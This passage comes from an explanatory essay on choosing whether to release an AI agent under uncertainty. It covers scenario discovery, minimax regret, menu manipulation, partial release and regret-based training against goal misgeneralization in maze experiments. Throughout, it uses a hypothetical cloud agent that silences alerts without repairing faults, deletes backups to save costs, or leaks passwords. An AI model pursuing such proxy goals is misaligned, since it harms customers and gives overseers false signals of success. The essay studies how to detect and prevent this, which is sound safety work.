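ter Horst and colleagues measured how much this matters using shapes whose true boundaries they knew. On a rectangle tilted by 45 degrees, with some noise around its edges, PRIM's box had 79% coverage and 80% density. On a barbell shape, it found the two round ends but missed the bar between them, for 68% coverage and 93% density. They also tried a method that can cut at any angle. On the barbell it raised coverage to 88%, but density fell to 79%, and its single region needed four inequalities that each combined several factors. They concluded that it did not outperform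 PRIM.

Another approach, proposed by Dalal, Han and colleagues (2013) in *Improving scenario discovery using orthogonal rotations*, is to rotate the factors before running PRIM, so that the limits apply to combinations of factors. For the cloud agent, a natural combination is $fL$, the average loss per task before review. The condition "$fL$ at least 10" catches all nine failures, with a density of 75%. Adding review separates the failures perfectly, because the agent fails exactly when $fL(1-m) > 3$. In a real simulator, nobody would know this formula in advance, and a rotation might produce a combination such as 0.6 times one factor minus 0.4 times another, which is hard to explain to a manager.

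In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) interviewed experts and ran two experiments on how people judge the results of scenario discovery. Participants preferred the extra accuracy and simplicity that rotation provides, but mainly when the combined factors were similar in concept. That would favour $fL$, because both parts describe losses from the agent's mistakes. People would probably be less willing to accept a combination of reviewer fatigue and database size, even if it fitted the failures better.

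### Factors nobody put in the simulator

Sampling cannot reveal a factor that the model leaves out. Suppose the agent has also learned to keep costs down, and sometimes deletes old backups to save storage. If the simulator never includes a customer who needs an old backup, this behaviour will not appear as a failure in any simulated future. The option with backups would look especially safe, even though the agent could be deleting the backups that make it safe. The search for counterexamples in the carbon study has the same limit, because it could only vary the 30 inputs the model already had.

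Because an RDM analysis can leave out a factor that matters, the process is meant to be repeated. People with different worries help frame the problem, see the results, and can add factors before the next round. This helps when a participant suspects the missing factor, but it does nothing about a proxy goal that nobody has thought of.

Records of real use can help more. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) includes a template for labelling recorded agent sessions with the main way each one failed, a definition of that failure, supporting quotations from the record, and something that could have prevented it. A developer could compare these labels with the factors in the simulator. If a label such as "deleted data to reduce cost" kept appearing in trial sessions and matched no factor, the simulator would need a new one. This method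 can still only find failures that have happened and were recorded in enough detail to recognise.

### Mistaking a discovered scenario for a likely one

"Density 87.5%" means that reviewed release fails in seven of the eight tested futures inside the box. It doesn't measure how likely a customer is to fall inside the box, or how likely failure is for one who does, because the developer chose the eight futures to cover a range, not to match how often they occur. A manager who hears "we found a scenario in which the agent fails 87.5% of the time" may cancel a release over conditions that almost never arise. The team could also underestimate the risk by planning only for the named scenario and forgetting the two failures outside it.

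There isn't much evidence on how often people make these mistakes. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, noted that few researchers had tested how scenarios and forecasts affect decisions. In the interviews by Parker and colleagues, experts found traditional scenarios, written without an algorithm, easier to understand and most useful for deciding what an analysis should cover. They thought scenarios discovered by an algorithm contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and choosing between options. These results don't show whether people judge likelihood correctly or make better decisions.

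The developer can make the misreading harder by giving the manager a report that describes the box in terms of customers ("companies where the agent could silence one alert in ten without fixing anything, and where an unrepaired fault costs 100 or more"), lists the failures outside it, and gives the 3% break-even figure next to the density. The manager would then have to ask how many such customers there are, and may get a better answer from the sales team than from the simulator.

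## Minimax regret as a rule for choosing whether to deploy

Robust Decision Making can show a developer where each option fails and still leave the choice open. In the carbon tax study, the researchers compared policies by regret and then judged the overall pattern. Other researchers require only that regret stay acceptably small in most futures. Minimax regret settles the choice by picking the option whose largest regret is smallest.

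### Savage's ladder

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as a change to maximin, the mathematician Abraham Wald's rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) argues against maximin with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder loses 1 whether or not it is sound. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is not. The worst case is −1 for replacing the ladder and −10 for using it, so someone who follows maximin replaces it, however many tests suggest that it is sound.

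Under minimax regret, test results can affect the decision. Replacing a sound ladder has a regret of 2, and using a defective one has a regret of 9, so without a test, minimax regret also favours replacing the ladder. If a test is wrong 5% of the time, following it has an average regret of 0.45 when the ladder is defective and 0.1 when it is sound. Its largest average regret is therefore 0.45, compared with 2 for always replacing the ladder. Maximin still favours always replacing it, because following the test averages −1.45 when the ladder is defective, slightly worse than the −1 from replacing it.

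Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a similar result for a large class of choices between a new policy and the status quo, where maximin keeps the status quo whatever the data show. That makes maximin a poor rule for a developer who is paying for tests. The paper also finds that minimax regret may not settle the decision. When the data leave a wide enough range of possible effects, infinitely many ways of acting on them minimise the largest regret, and some of these lead to quite different decisions from the same results. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, discusses a 1992 argument by Parmigiani that minimax regret can ignore information just as maximin does.

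Regret also counts the loss from holding back a good agent. If the cloud agent would meet no distinguishing situations, not releasing it gives up 8 per task. Maximin ignores that loss because it compares only worst cases, and not releasing is always worth 2. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), the economist Charles Manski observes that people commonly put the burden of proof on an innovation, but he sees no intrinsic reason to treat wrongly adopting it as worse than wrongly rejecting it.

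Some of the damage from a release may be permanent, while a delay can end next month. That is a good reason to enter a larger loss for release in the payoffs, where other people can challenge the number, but a weaker reason to leave out the losses from delay altogether.

### How large a shift to allow for

Suppose the developer thinks $f$, the share of distinguishing situations, could be anywhere from 0 to some limit $F$. With $L = 100$ and $m = 0.8$, full release is worth $10 - 100f$ per task, reviewed release is worth $6 - 20f$, and no release is worth 2.

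If $F = 0.5$, only $f = 0$ and $f = 0.5$ need checking, because each option's value is linear in $f$ and its regret is therefore largest at one end of the range. At $f = 0$, the best option is full release, worth 10, so reviewed release has a regret of 4 and no release a regret of 8. At $f = 0.5$, the best option is no release, worth 2. Full release is then worth −40 and reviewed release −4, so their regrets are 42 and 6. The largest regrets are 42 for full release, 6 for reviewed release and 8 for no release, so reviewed release is the minimax regret choice.

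| Limit $F$ | Largest regret, full | Largest regret, reviewed | Largest regret, none | Minimax regret selects | Maximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 4 | 8 | Full | Full |
| 0.08 | 2.4 | 4 | 8 | Full | Reviewed |
| 0.15 | 8 | 4 | 8 | Reviewed | Reviewed |
| 0.3 | 22 | 4 | 8 | Reviewed | None |
| 0.5 | 42 | 6 | 8 | Reviewed | None |
| 0.7 | 62 | 10 | 8 | None | None |

Minimax regret selects full release when $F$ is below 0.1, reviewed release from 0.1 to 0.6, and no release above 0.6. Maximin switches at lower values, to reviewed release at 0.05 and to no release at 0.2.

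The developer doesn't need probabilities for this, but does need a defensible limit on the shift. The limit can be rough, since anything between 0.1 and 0.6 leads to reviewed release. But a developer who cannot rule out any value has to set $F$ at 1, where reviewed release has a regret of 16 and the developer withholds the agent. The developer's limit of 0.5 is also not far below 0.6, so raising it to 0.65 would reverse the decision.

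Savage thought the rule most acceptable when the largest regret of its choice is small compared with what other serious options could lose in reasonably credible futures. At $F = 0.5$, the largest regret is 6 for reviewed release, 42 for full release and 8 for no release, so the case for reviewed release is strong against full release but weak against no release. The rule also doesn't take the requirement $r$ into account. Reviewed release is worth −4 when $f$ is 0.5, so a manager who needs at least 3 may reject it despite its low regret.

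### An option that nobody chooses

The best-known objection to minimax regret comes from another statistician, Herman Chernoff. Suppose someone adds the sandbox study, worth $14f$, to the menu, with $F$ still at 0.5.

| Option | Value at $f = 0$ | Value at $f = 0.5$ | Largest regret without the study | Largest regret with the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | −40 | 42 | 47 |
| Reviewed release | 6 | −4 | 6 | 11 |
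| No release | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Sandbox study | 0 | 7 | – | 10 |

The study would be worth 7 if half of all tasks were distinguishing situations, so adding it as an option raises the best available payoff in that case from 2 to 7. This raises the largest regret of reviewed release from 6 to 11. Not releasing has its largest regret at the other end of the range, where the study is worth nothing, so that regret stays at 8. The study's largest regret is 10, so the developer doesn't run it, but adding it as an option changes the choice from reviewed release to no release.

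This breaks a condition that many theorists regard as basic to rational choice. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) lists several names for it, including the Chernoff axiom and independence of irrelevant alternatives. An option that is acceptable on a long menu must remain acceptable when some of the other options are removed. Minimax regret selects the option of no release from the menu of four, but that option becomes unacceptable when the study is removed. Savage compares this to a shopper who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore buys a duck instead of a chicken.

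One defence is that a menu can carry information. If an engineer proposes the study after watching the agent silence several alerts, the proposal is a sign that $f$ may be high. *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man* (2019) states the assumption behind the condition, which is that a larger menu adds no knowledge that would change how the decision-maker ranks the old options. This defence justifies some real reversals, but not the one in the table, where the payoffs and the range of $f$ stayed the same. A developer who learned something from the engineer's proposal should change $F$ and redo the calculation.

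Savage accepts that the inconsistency is real but considers it tolerable. He knew of nobody who claimed that the rule finds the best option. People use it as a rule of thumb when they can't say what "best" means, and he argues that anyone who could rank all the options consistently and sensibly would in practice have assigned probabilities. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves a related result, that every rule based on regrets violates the condition unless it reduces to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Maximin satisfies the condition but ignores the tests on the ladder. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight properties that a rational criterion should have and notes that none of the commonly used criteria has them all. A choice that depends on which other options are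 on the menu may be acceptable for people who cannot agree on probabilities, but it is harder to justify for a developer who could have agreed on them and didn't try.

The reversal also looks less odd when a group makes the decision. Savage imagines a banquet committee that is about to settle on chicken, learns that goose is available, and compromises on duck. He describes a version of minimax regret for groups whose members want the same things but judge the probabilities differently. For each option, each member estimates how much the group would lose by choosing it over that member's favourite, and the group picks the option whose largest estimated loss is smallest. If the study is unavailable, a developer convinced that $f$ is 0 would put the loss from reviewed release at 4, and a reviewer convinced that $f$ is 0.5 would put it at 6, so neither would think it a terrible mistake. Savage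 admits that this version is undemocratic, because an opinion counts the same however many people hold it, and that members might lie about their opinions to sway the result.

### Rigging the menu

If a rejected option can change the choice, someone can add one to get the result they want. Suppose a manager wants full release at $F = 0.5$, although its maximum regret is 42. The manager proposes "unrestricted release", in which the agent may change any customer's systems without keeping a log, and values it at $60 - 1000f$. At $f = 0$ it would be worth 60, which raises the other options' regrets there to 50 (full), 54 (reviewed) and 58 (none). Unrestricted release has a regret of 442 at $f = 0.5$, so nobody would pick it. But full release now has the lowest maximum regret, 50, so the rule selects it.

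This works because the new option adds the same 50 to every old option's regret at $f = 0$. When the addition is large enough, every old option has its maximum regret at $f = 0$, where full release is the best of them. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* proves that any option that performs best in at least one scenario can be made the minimax regret choice in this way.

*Maximin Safety* (2015) explains that adding an option that is never strictly the best in any future leaves the minimax regret ranking unchanged. A reviewer looking for such options therefore needs to check only the rejected ones that are strictly best in some future. The reviewer can remove each in turn and see whether the choice changes. If it does, the next step is to ask who would carry the option out and where its payoffs came from. Unrestricted release would probably be dropped from the menu at this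 point. The sandbox study might stay if the company has the staff and the budget, and the developer would then have to report that the recommendation depends on including it.

Leaving out a genuine option is harder to catch. A developer who wanted reviewed release at $F = 0.5$ could help their case by not mentioning the study, and a reviewer would not discover the omission by deleting rows from the table. It helps to ask the engineers and customers for options before anyone calculates any regrets.

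### Releasing the agent on some of the tasks

So far, each option has applied to every task. The developer could also diversify by releasing the agent on a share of tasks and leaving the rest to the existing tools.

Manski illustrates the idea with an imaginary disease, x-pox, which kills everyone who goes untreated. There are two treatments, but only one works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If everyone gets the same treatment, either the whole population lives or the whole population dies. If half get each, half are certain to survive. Manski thinks a health agency could reasonably defend either policy, but minimax regret favours the split.

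For the cloud agent, suppose that review is impossible, so the only options are full release and no release, and that $F$ is 0.2. Full release could then be worth anything from 10 down to −10, while no release is worth 2. If the developer releases the agent on a share $x$ of tasks, the regret is $8(1-x)$ when $f$ is 0, because the other tasks miss out on a good agent. When $f$ is 0.2, the regret is $12x$. The largest regret is smallest when these are equal:

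$$x = \frac{10 - 2}{10 - (-10)} = 0.4.$$

Releasing on 40% of tasks has a largest regret of 4.8, compared with 12 for full release and 8 for none. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula. If $M_a$ and $M_b$ are the most that each of two options could lose relative to the other, the best split between them has a largest regret of $M_a M_b/(M_a + M_b)$, which here is $12 \times 8/20 = 4.8$.

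If review is possible, reviewing every task lowers the largest regret to 4, which is better than this split. Using full release on a quarter of tasks and reviewed release on the rest lowers it further, to 3.

Someone who maximises expected value would usually not split the tasks. In *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks* (Manski, 2005), one x-pox treatment has a 70% chance of being the right one. A planner who maximises the expected number of survivors gives it to everybody, but one who maximises the expected logarithm of the survival rate, which heavily penalises extinction, gives it to 70%. A developer who has probabilities may therefore still want a partial release if they give very bad average outcomes more than proportional weight.

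The calculation assumes that the chosen tasks resemble the others, which a random draw would ensure on average. Customers may object to getting different treatment for the same price. Manski replies that a random draw gives them all the same chance of each treatment, even though they end up treated differently, and that societies already accept this in tax audits and jury service.

A more serious limit is that one task's treatment must not affect the others, which Montiel Olea and colleagues call the default assumption in the literature. The tasks can still share the same uncertainty. In x-pox, everybody's fate depends on one unknown fact, and splitting the population still works. Splitting becomes a problem when harm is correlated because the tasks share systems. Suppose all the customers depend on one login service, and releasing the agent on 40% of tasks does as much damage as releasing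 it on all of them. At $f = 0.2$ the company would lose the full 20 per task but get only part of the benefit. The partial release would be worth −14.8, and its regret would be 16.8, compared with 12 for full release. Manski gives the example of carbon emissions, where governments could set different rules for different firms but everyone would still share one climate.

Partial release also does little to prevent harm that a single task can cause. Suppose one task in a thousand gives the agent an opportunity to leak every customer's passwords, and the agent takes it. A leak is practically certain over 10,000 independent tasks and still about 98% likely over 4,000. Here the developer would do better to restrict what the agent can access in each task than to reduce the number of tasks.

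### Scales, missing options and extreme futures

Maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. Regret is a difference between two payoffs, so staff time, outages and lost customers must all be measured on one scale, where the size of a difference is meaningful. If the company decides that an outage is twice as bad as it had assumed, $L$ becomes 200. At $F = 0.5$, the largest regret of reviewed release then rises from 6 to 16, and the choice changes to no release. Savage concedes that people can seldom write down their payoffs very accurately, but he considers this manageable where something countable, such as money, lives or working hours, is nearly proportional to what people care about. That is true for a developer whose main worry is repair bills, but not for one weighing repair bills against injuries.

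Regret also depends on knowing the best available option in each future. Before anyone thought of the sandbox study, the largest regret of reviewed release appeared to be 6, but it was really 11. With a real agent, the developer would have to simulate every option in every future to find the best one, and would still miss any option that nobody had proposed. The list of futures may also be incomplete. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that decision theory starts from a list of everything that could happen and does not address possibilities missing from it.

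Finally, a single extreme future can determine which option minimax regret chooses. If the developer raises $F$ from 0.5 to 0.7, the rule ranks no release above reviewed release because of what would happen at $f = 0.7$, even if everyone thinks that value is barely possible. Savage describes an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that American cars would no longer use internal combustion engines by 1970. Under minimax regret, he would toss a coin to decide whether to accept it, although betting against the change was plainly a sound investment. In the preface to the 1972 edition, he lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics and recommends personal probabilities instead.

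A milder remedy is to give less weight to the regrets in futures that people find hard to believe. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) develops a general form of this, with weights on whole probability distributions. If the developer halves the regrets at $f = 0.7$ and leaves those at $f = 0$ unchanged, the regret of reviewed release at $f = 0.7$ falls from 10 to 5, and reviewed release again beats no release, which scores 8. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so they are not quite probabilities. But a developer and a reviewer who disagree about how likely $f = 0.7$ is will probably disagree about its weight too.

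## Training agents to minimise worst-case regret

A developer can use minimax regret to choose among releases of an existing agent, or apply it earlier, during training. Even if nobody knows how common distinguishing situations will be after release, a program can search for the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, and the developer can train the agent on those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied whether this prevents goal misgeneralization, using two theorems and experiments in small mazes.

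### The two theorems

The running example is a mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. In training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so going to the corner is a proxy goal. A level is one layout of the maze, and scores run from 0 to 1.

In a non-distinguishing level, every best way of pursuing the proxy goal is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal. In a $C$-distinguishing level, at least one best way of pursuing the proxy goal scores more than $C$ below the best possible score on the intended goal. The definition requires only one such way because a mouse heading for the corner may happen to run over the cheese. A proxy-distinguishing shift is a move from a training mix with a share $\alpha$ of $C$-distinguishing levels to a deployment mix with a larger share $\beta$, where all the other levels in both mixes are non-distinguishing.

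The first theorem is the one described earlier, that a proxy-following agent can pass ordinary training when distinguishing situations are rare enough. Let $V(\pi)$ be the average score of an agent $\pi$, and $V^*$ the best possible average. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the training tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is such an agent for which

$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi) \ge V^*_{\text{train}} - \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) < V^*_{\text{deploy}} - \beta C.$$

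Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.8$. The agent's training average is at most 0.01 below the best, which is within the tolerance of 0.02. In deployment, its average is more than $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ below the best.

The second theorem replaces the average score with the largest regret, measured against the best possible score in each level. Suppose training finds an agent whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest that any agent could achieve. Then

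$$V_{\text{deploy}}(\pi) \ge V^*_{\text{deploy}} - \varepsilon,$$

whatever $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $C$ are. With the same numbers, this agent falls at most 0.02 short in deployment.

An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. An agent within 0.02 of that has a regret of at most 0.02 in every level, and therefore in any mix of levels. The proxy-following agent cannot meet this bound, because a single distinguishing level gives it a regret above 0.8. Ordinary training hid the problem because such levels were rare, but worst-case regret does not depend on how common a level is.

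Conversely, an agent that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best score under every possible mix must be an approximately minimax-regret agent. If the search for bad levels is imperfect but always finds levels whose regret is within $\eta$ of the largest, the shortfall in deployment is at most $\varepsilon + \eta$.

The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot see everything that matters. Suppose two levels look identical, but the agent must turn left in one and right in the other, scoring 1 for the correct turn and 0 for the wrong one. It can do no better than toss a coin, which gives it a regret of 0.5 in each level. Even if neither level occurs in deployment, the bound on regret in deployment rises from 0.02 to 0.52, because the agent can now lose about 0.5 in any other level without raising its largest regret. The cloud agent would have a similar problem if a full disk and a broken sensor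 produced the same alert.

In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) had already described how a program that always picks the levels with the highest regret keeps returning to the ambiguous ones, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and neglects levels where it could still improve. Their remedy is to hold the agent's behaviour fixed in the ambiguous levels, minimise the largest regret over the rest, and repeat. This method worked much better than the standard one in environments with a lot of unavoidable regret, though they present the algorithm only as a proof of concept.

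### How the training loop picks levels

Researchers call this family of methods unsupervised environment design. Training becomes a game between the agent and an adversary, a program that chooses levels where the agent's regret is high. In the original version, PAIRED (2020), a second agent plays the same levels. The adversary estimates regret by subtracting the first agent's score from the second's (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026).

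Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two later methods that store useful levels instead. Prioritized level replay (PLR) alternates between searching for levels and training on them. To search, it draws new levels at random from the training mix, runs the agent on them without any learning, and estimates its regret on each. It stores the levels with the highest estimates in a buffer, which held 4,096 levels in these experiments. To train, it runs the agent on levels from the buffer, updating both the agent and the regret estimates. As the agent masters a level, its regret there falls and other levels replace that one in the buffer.

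ACCEL does all this and, after each round of training, also makes edited copies of the levels it has just used. It estimates the agent's regret on these copies and keeps the ones with the highest regret. If the cloud agent silenced a disk alert, PLR could replay that alert repeatedly, while ACCEL could also present it with a larger disk or a different database.

Both methods need an estimate of regret, and the researchers compared two ways to calculate it. The "max-latest" estimate is the highest score the agent has achieved in a level minus its latest average score there. The "oracle-latest" estimate replaces the agent's highest score with the highest possible score, which the researchers could calculate because the mazes were small. They included it to simulate better estimators than developers have in practice.

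### What happened in the mazes

The experiments used three environments, each a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0% and 100%. They then tested every agent on distinguishing levels. The last column gives the approximate share at which agents trained the ordinary way on a fixed mix stopped misgeneralizing.

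| Environment | Usual level | Distinguishing level | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 10% |

When agents failed, they were usually pursuing the proxy goal competently. They still did well in the usual levels, but in levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

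The 2% that greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun is therefore not a safe rule of thumb. The threshold also depends on how prominent the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers put the dish's position into the agent's input six times and the cheese's position only once. When they included each once, ordinary training became fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. A developer whose agent sees a bright red alert but has to search for the state of the database should probably expect a higher threshold.

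The regret-based methods usually generalized correctly even when distinguishing levels were much rarer. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them did so when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. The adversary trained the agent on these levels far more often than they occurred in the original mix. ACCEL with the true best scores did best and was robust in all three environments at every nonzero share tested. PLR with estimated regret was generally the least robust of these methods.

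In Keys and Chests, though, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and the mouse has never opened more than one chest there. If it opens one on its latest run, the max-latest estimate of its regret is zero, although it could have opened two more. A mouse seldom opens all three by chance, so the estimates were too low in the levels that mattered. ACCEL's ability to edit levels seems to have made things worse by giving the adversary more ways to act on its mistaken estimates.

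Running ordinary training for longer also helps a little. In Cheese on a Dish, when 1 level in 1,000 was distinguishing, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the original 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training reduced misgeneralization less than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods. Each step of regret-based training took about twice as long, because the adversary has to try out levels, so the advantage is smaller in training time than in steps.

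Even the best results had blind spots. When the researchers moved the cheese to each open square of one maze in turn, an otherwise successful agent did badly when the cheese was in some positions.

### Why training for the worst score fails

In maximin training, the adversary looks for the levels with the lowest scores instead of the highest regret. It can find such levels without improving the agent. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every agent scores zero, including a perfect one. Every agent then has the same worst case, so an agent that runs to the corner counts as a maximin solution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can be optimal under maximin and still get only the minimum score required in deployment, which is set by the best score possible in the adversary's worst levels.

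In Cheese in the Corner, levels with unreachable cheese made up about 80% of the adversary's buffer under most training mixes, compared with about 18% of randomly generated usual levels. The agents learned so little that they did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

Regret avoids this because it is zero in an impossible level, where even a perfect agent would fail. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that regret is also low in a level the agent has mastered. The search therefore concentrates on levels that are difficult but possible.

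### Estimating regret without knowing the best score

That advantage disappears if the estimates of regret are bad. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that the common ones were. They compared two standard estimates with the agent's success rate on each of 2,500 levels in a simulated robot navigation task. The estimates tracked success more than regret, so the adversary spent much of the training on levels the agent could already solve. Using true regret worked well in environments simple enough to calculate it.

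They proposed scoring levels by "learnability" instead. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, learnability is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Training on levels with high learnability beat the regret-based methods in their tests. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same score, because calculating exact regret requires the best possible agent for each level.

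Learnability has a serious weakness when the worry is goal misgeneralization. A mouse that always runs to the corner and never touches the cheese has $p = 0$, so the level scores zero despite its large regret. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that learnability ignores situations that are possible but not yet solved by the agent. The same paper criticises PAIRED's second agent as an estimator. Training that agent properly takes a lot of computing, so a developer who wants better estimates can check fewer situations.

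Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, estimated regret from the agent's forecasts of its own score. If the agent forecast a high score at some point in a run and then did badly, the difference counts as regret. They tested this estimate in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first, a situation that rarely arises in randomly generated mazes. PLR did extremely poorly with the older estimates and much better with the new one. Learnability also did poorly.

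But this estimate shares part of learnability's blind spot. To keep the adversary from choosing impossible levels, Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. An agent that ignores the cheese completely would make many possible levels look impossible. How much this matters depends on how often the agent reaches the cheese by accident. Their experiments weren't designed to test this, since they measured how many mazes an agent could solve.

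Other recent work improves the same methods. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) adds a term for how badly a learned model predicts what happens next in a level. After the same amount of training, its agents solved 22% more unfamiliar mazes than ACCEL's, using 6% more computing time. Earlier guarantees of minimax regret applied only if training converged. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that provably converges. The algorithm beat earlier methods in two of three environments.

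The developer of the cloud agent may have one advantage over these researchers. Engineers who plant a fault in a copied database already know how to repair it, so they have a good idea of the best possible result. That knowledge is close to the oracle that worked so well in the mazes, but it is available only for planted faults.

### From mazes to larger agents

When Mead and colleagues enlarged their mazes from 13 squares across to 17 and then 21, methods that draw levels at random and replay the useful ones fell well behind a trained generator that builds the maze as the agent explores it. Training with the generator took about four times as long. A company's cloud systems vary in far more ways than these mazes, so random sampling would presumably miss most of the rare situations.

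Language models might help by writing the training situations. In *COvolve* (2026), they write programs for both the environments and the agents that have to solve them, and the two compete in a zero-sum game. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* covers regret as one way of building training tasks for large models. It also covers a system that generates tasks from what is on a computer's screen and judges success from screenshots. None of this work appears to test whether regret-based training prevents goal misgeneralization in a large agent.

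Abdel Sadek and colleagues are optimistic about scaling up regret-based training because more capable AI systems should also make better adversaries, able to find or invent rare situations that a weak one would miss. That seems plausible as far as finding those situations goes. But large models usually go through several stages of training, whereas the mouse agents had regret-based training from the start. Brown and Young found that goals from an early stage can survive a later one, so a developer who adds regret-based training at the end may get less benefit from it.

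### What a release decision can use

If the second theorem applied to the cloud agent, uncertainty about $f$, the share of distinguishing situations, would be much less of a problem. A task is worth 10 when the agent handles it well and −90 when it follows the proxy goal instead, a range of 100, so a tolerance of 0.02 on that scale is 2 per task. Full release would then be worth at least 8 per task at every value of $f$ from 0 to 1, above the required 3, and the developer and the reviewer would not need to agree on how common distinguishing situations will be.

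Even then, the theorem limits only how far an agent falls short of the best possible one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that results of this kind cannot distinguish a beneficial agent from a harmful one. They propose comparing an agent with what would happen if nobody deployed it. If each mistake by the cloud agent lost 500 instead of 100, the same tolerance of 0.02 would allow an average loss of 10 per task. Full release could then be worth 0, less than the 2 from not releasing the agent, even though the theorem would still hold. The bound also applies to averages, so a shortfall of 0.02 in some situation could mean a small loss every time or a 2% chance of the worst outcome.

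The theorem also has conditions, and the developer would have trouble showing that any of them holds.

The adversary must be able to produce situations that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. PLR can only replay levels from the original mix, and ACCEL's edits in the main experiments never moved the cheese. When the researchers allowed edits that moved it in a further experiment, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even though the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result, that training in an environment that fits two goals equally well may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. If the simulator for the cloud agent has no alerts that the agent can silence, training against the largest regret is no protection. A proxy goal that nobody has thought of is less of an obstacle, because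 the adversary needs no description of the proxy, only the ability to build a situation that exposes it.

The reward must be correct in those unusual situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it is, but acknowledge that it may not be. An error could do more damage than in ordinary training, because the adversary would seek out the cases it affects. If the simulator counts a cleared alert as a success, an agent that takes an hour to repair the database appears to have high regret compared with one that silences the alert in a second. The adversary would then present more of these cases, giving the agent extra practice at silencing alerts. Judging success from screenshots carries the same risk.

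Training must also come close to the lowest possible worst-case regret, and inspecting a finished agent doesn't show whether it did. The failures in Keys and Chests show that using a regret-based method doesn't guarantee this. Testing can provide some evidence. Rutherford and colleagues run an agent ten times on each of 10,000 random solvable levels, select the levels where it did worst, and run it on those again so that bad luck in the first round doesn't distort the result. This is better than reporting an average, but the result depends on which levels are sampled. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 random levels include none.

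A developer can still use regret-based training to make a better agent, and then use tests to decide how much to rely on the improvement. Suppose that after such training the cloud agent follows the proxy goal in only a tenth of distinguishing situations, losing 100 each time. Full release is then worth $10 - 10f$ and meets the requirement of 3 up to $f = 0.7$, compared with 0.07 before. But the tenth may have been measured only on situations built by the same generator that trained the agent, and the agent may still follow the proxy goal in situations that generator cannot build. If the workload's distinguishing situations were all of that kind, the limit would return to 0.07.

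## How the methods compare, and the case for using probabilities

Better training can raise the value of $f$ at which full release of the cloud agent stops being acceptable, but the developer must still choose a release without knowing $f$. Info-gap, Robust Decision Making (RDM) and minimax regret can give different answers for the same agent. Someone who prefers ordinary expected value may see all three as elaborate ways to avoid the simple question of how common the developer expects distinguishing situations to be.

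| Method | What the developer must supply | What it returns | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Probabilities, and payoffs on a common scale | A ranking by average payoff | How little evidence supports the probabilities |
| Info-gap | A nominal estimate, a measure of distance from it, and a requirement | The largest error each option can tolerate | Options that do well only far from the estimate |
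| RDM | A simulator, a range for each uncertain factor, and a requirement | The conditions in which an option fails | Failures caused by factors missing from the simulator |
| Minimax regret | A bounded set of futures, a full list of options, and payoffs on a common scale | One option | The influence of a rejected option or one extreme future |

### Why the answers differ

The next table shows the results for the cloud agent. RDM varies $f$, $L$ and $m$, while the other rows fix $L$ at 100 and $m$ at 0.8.

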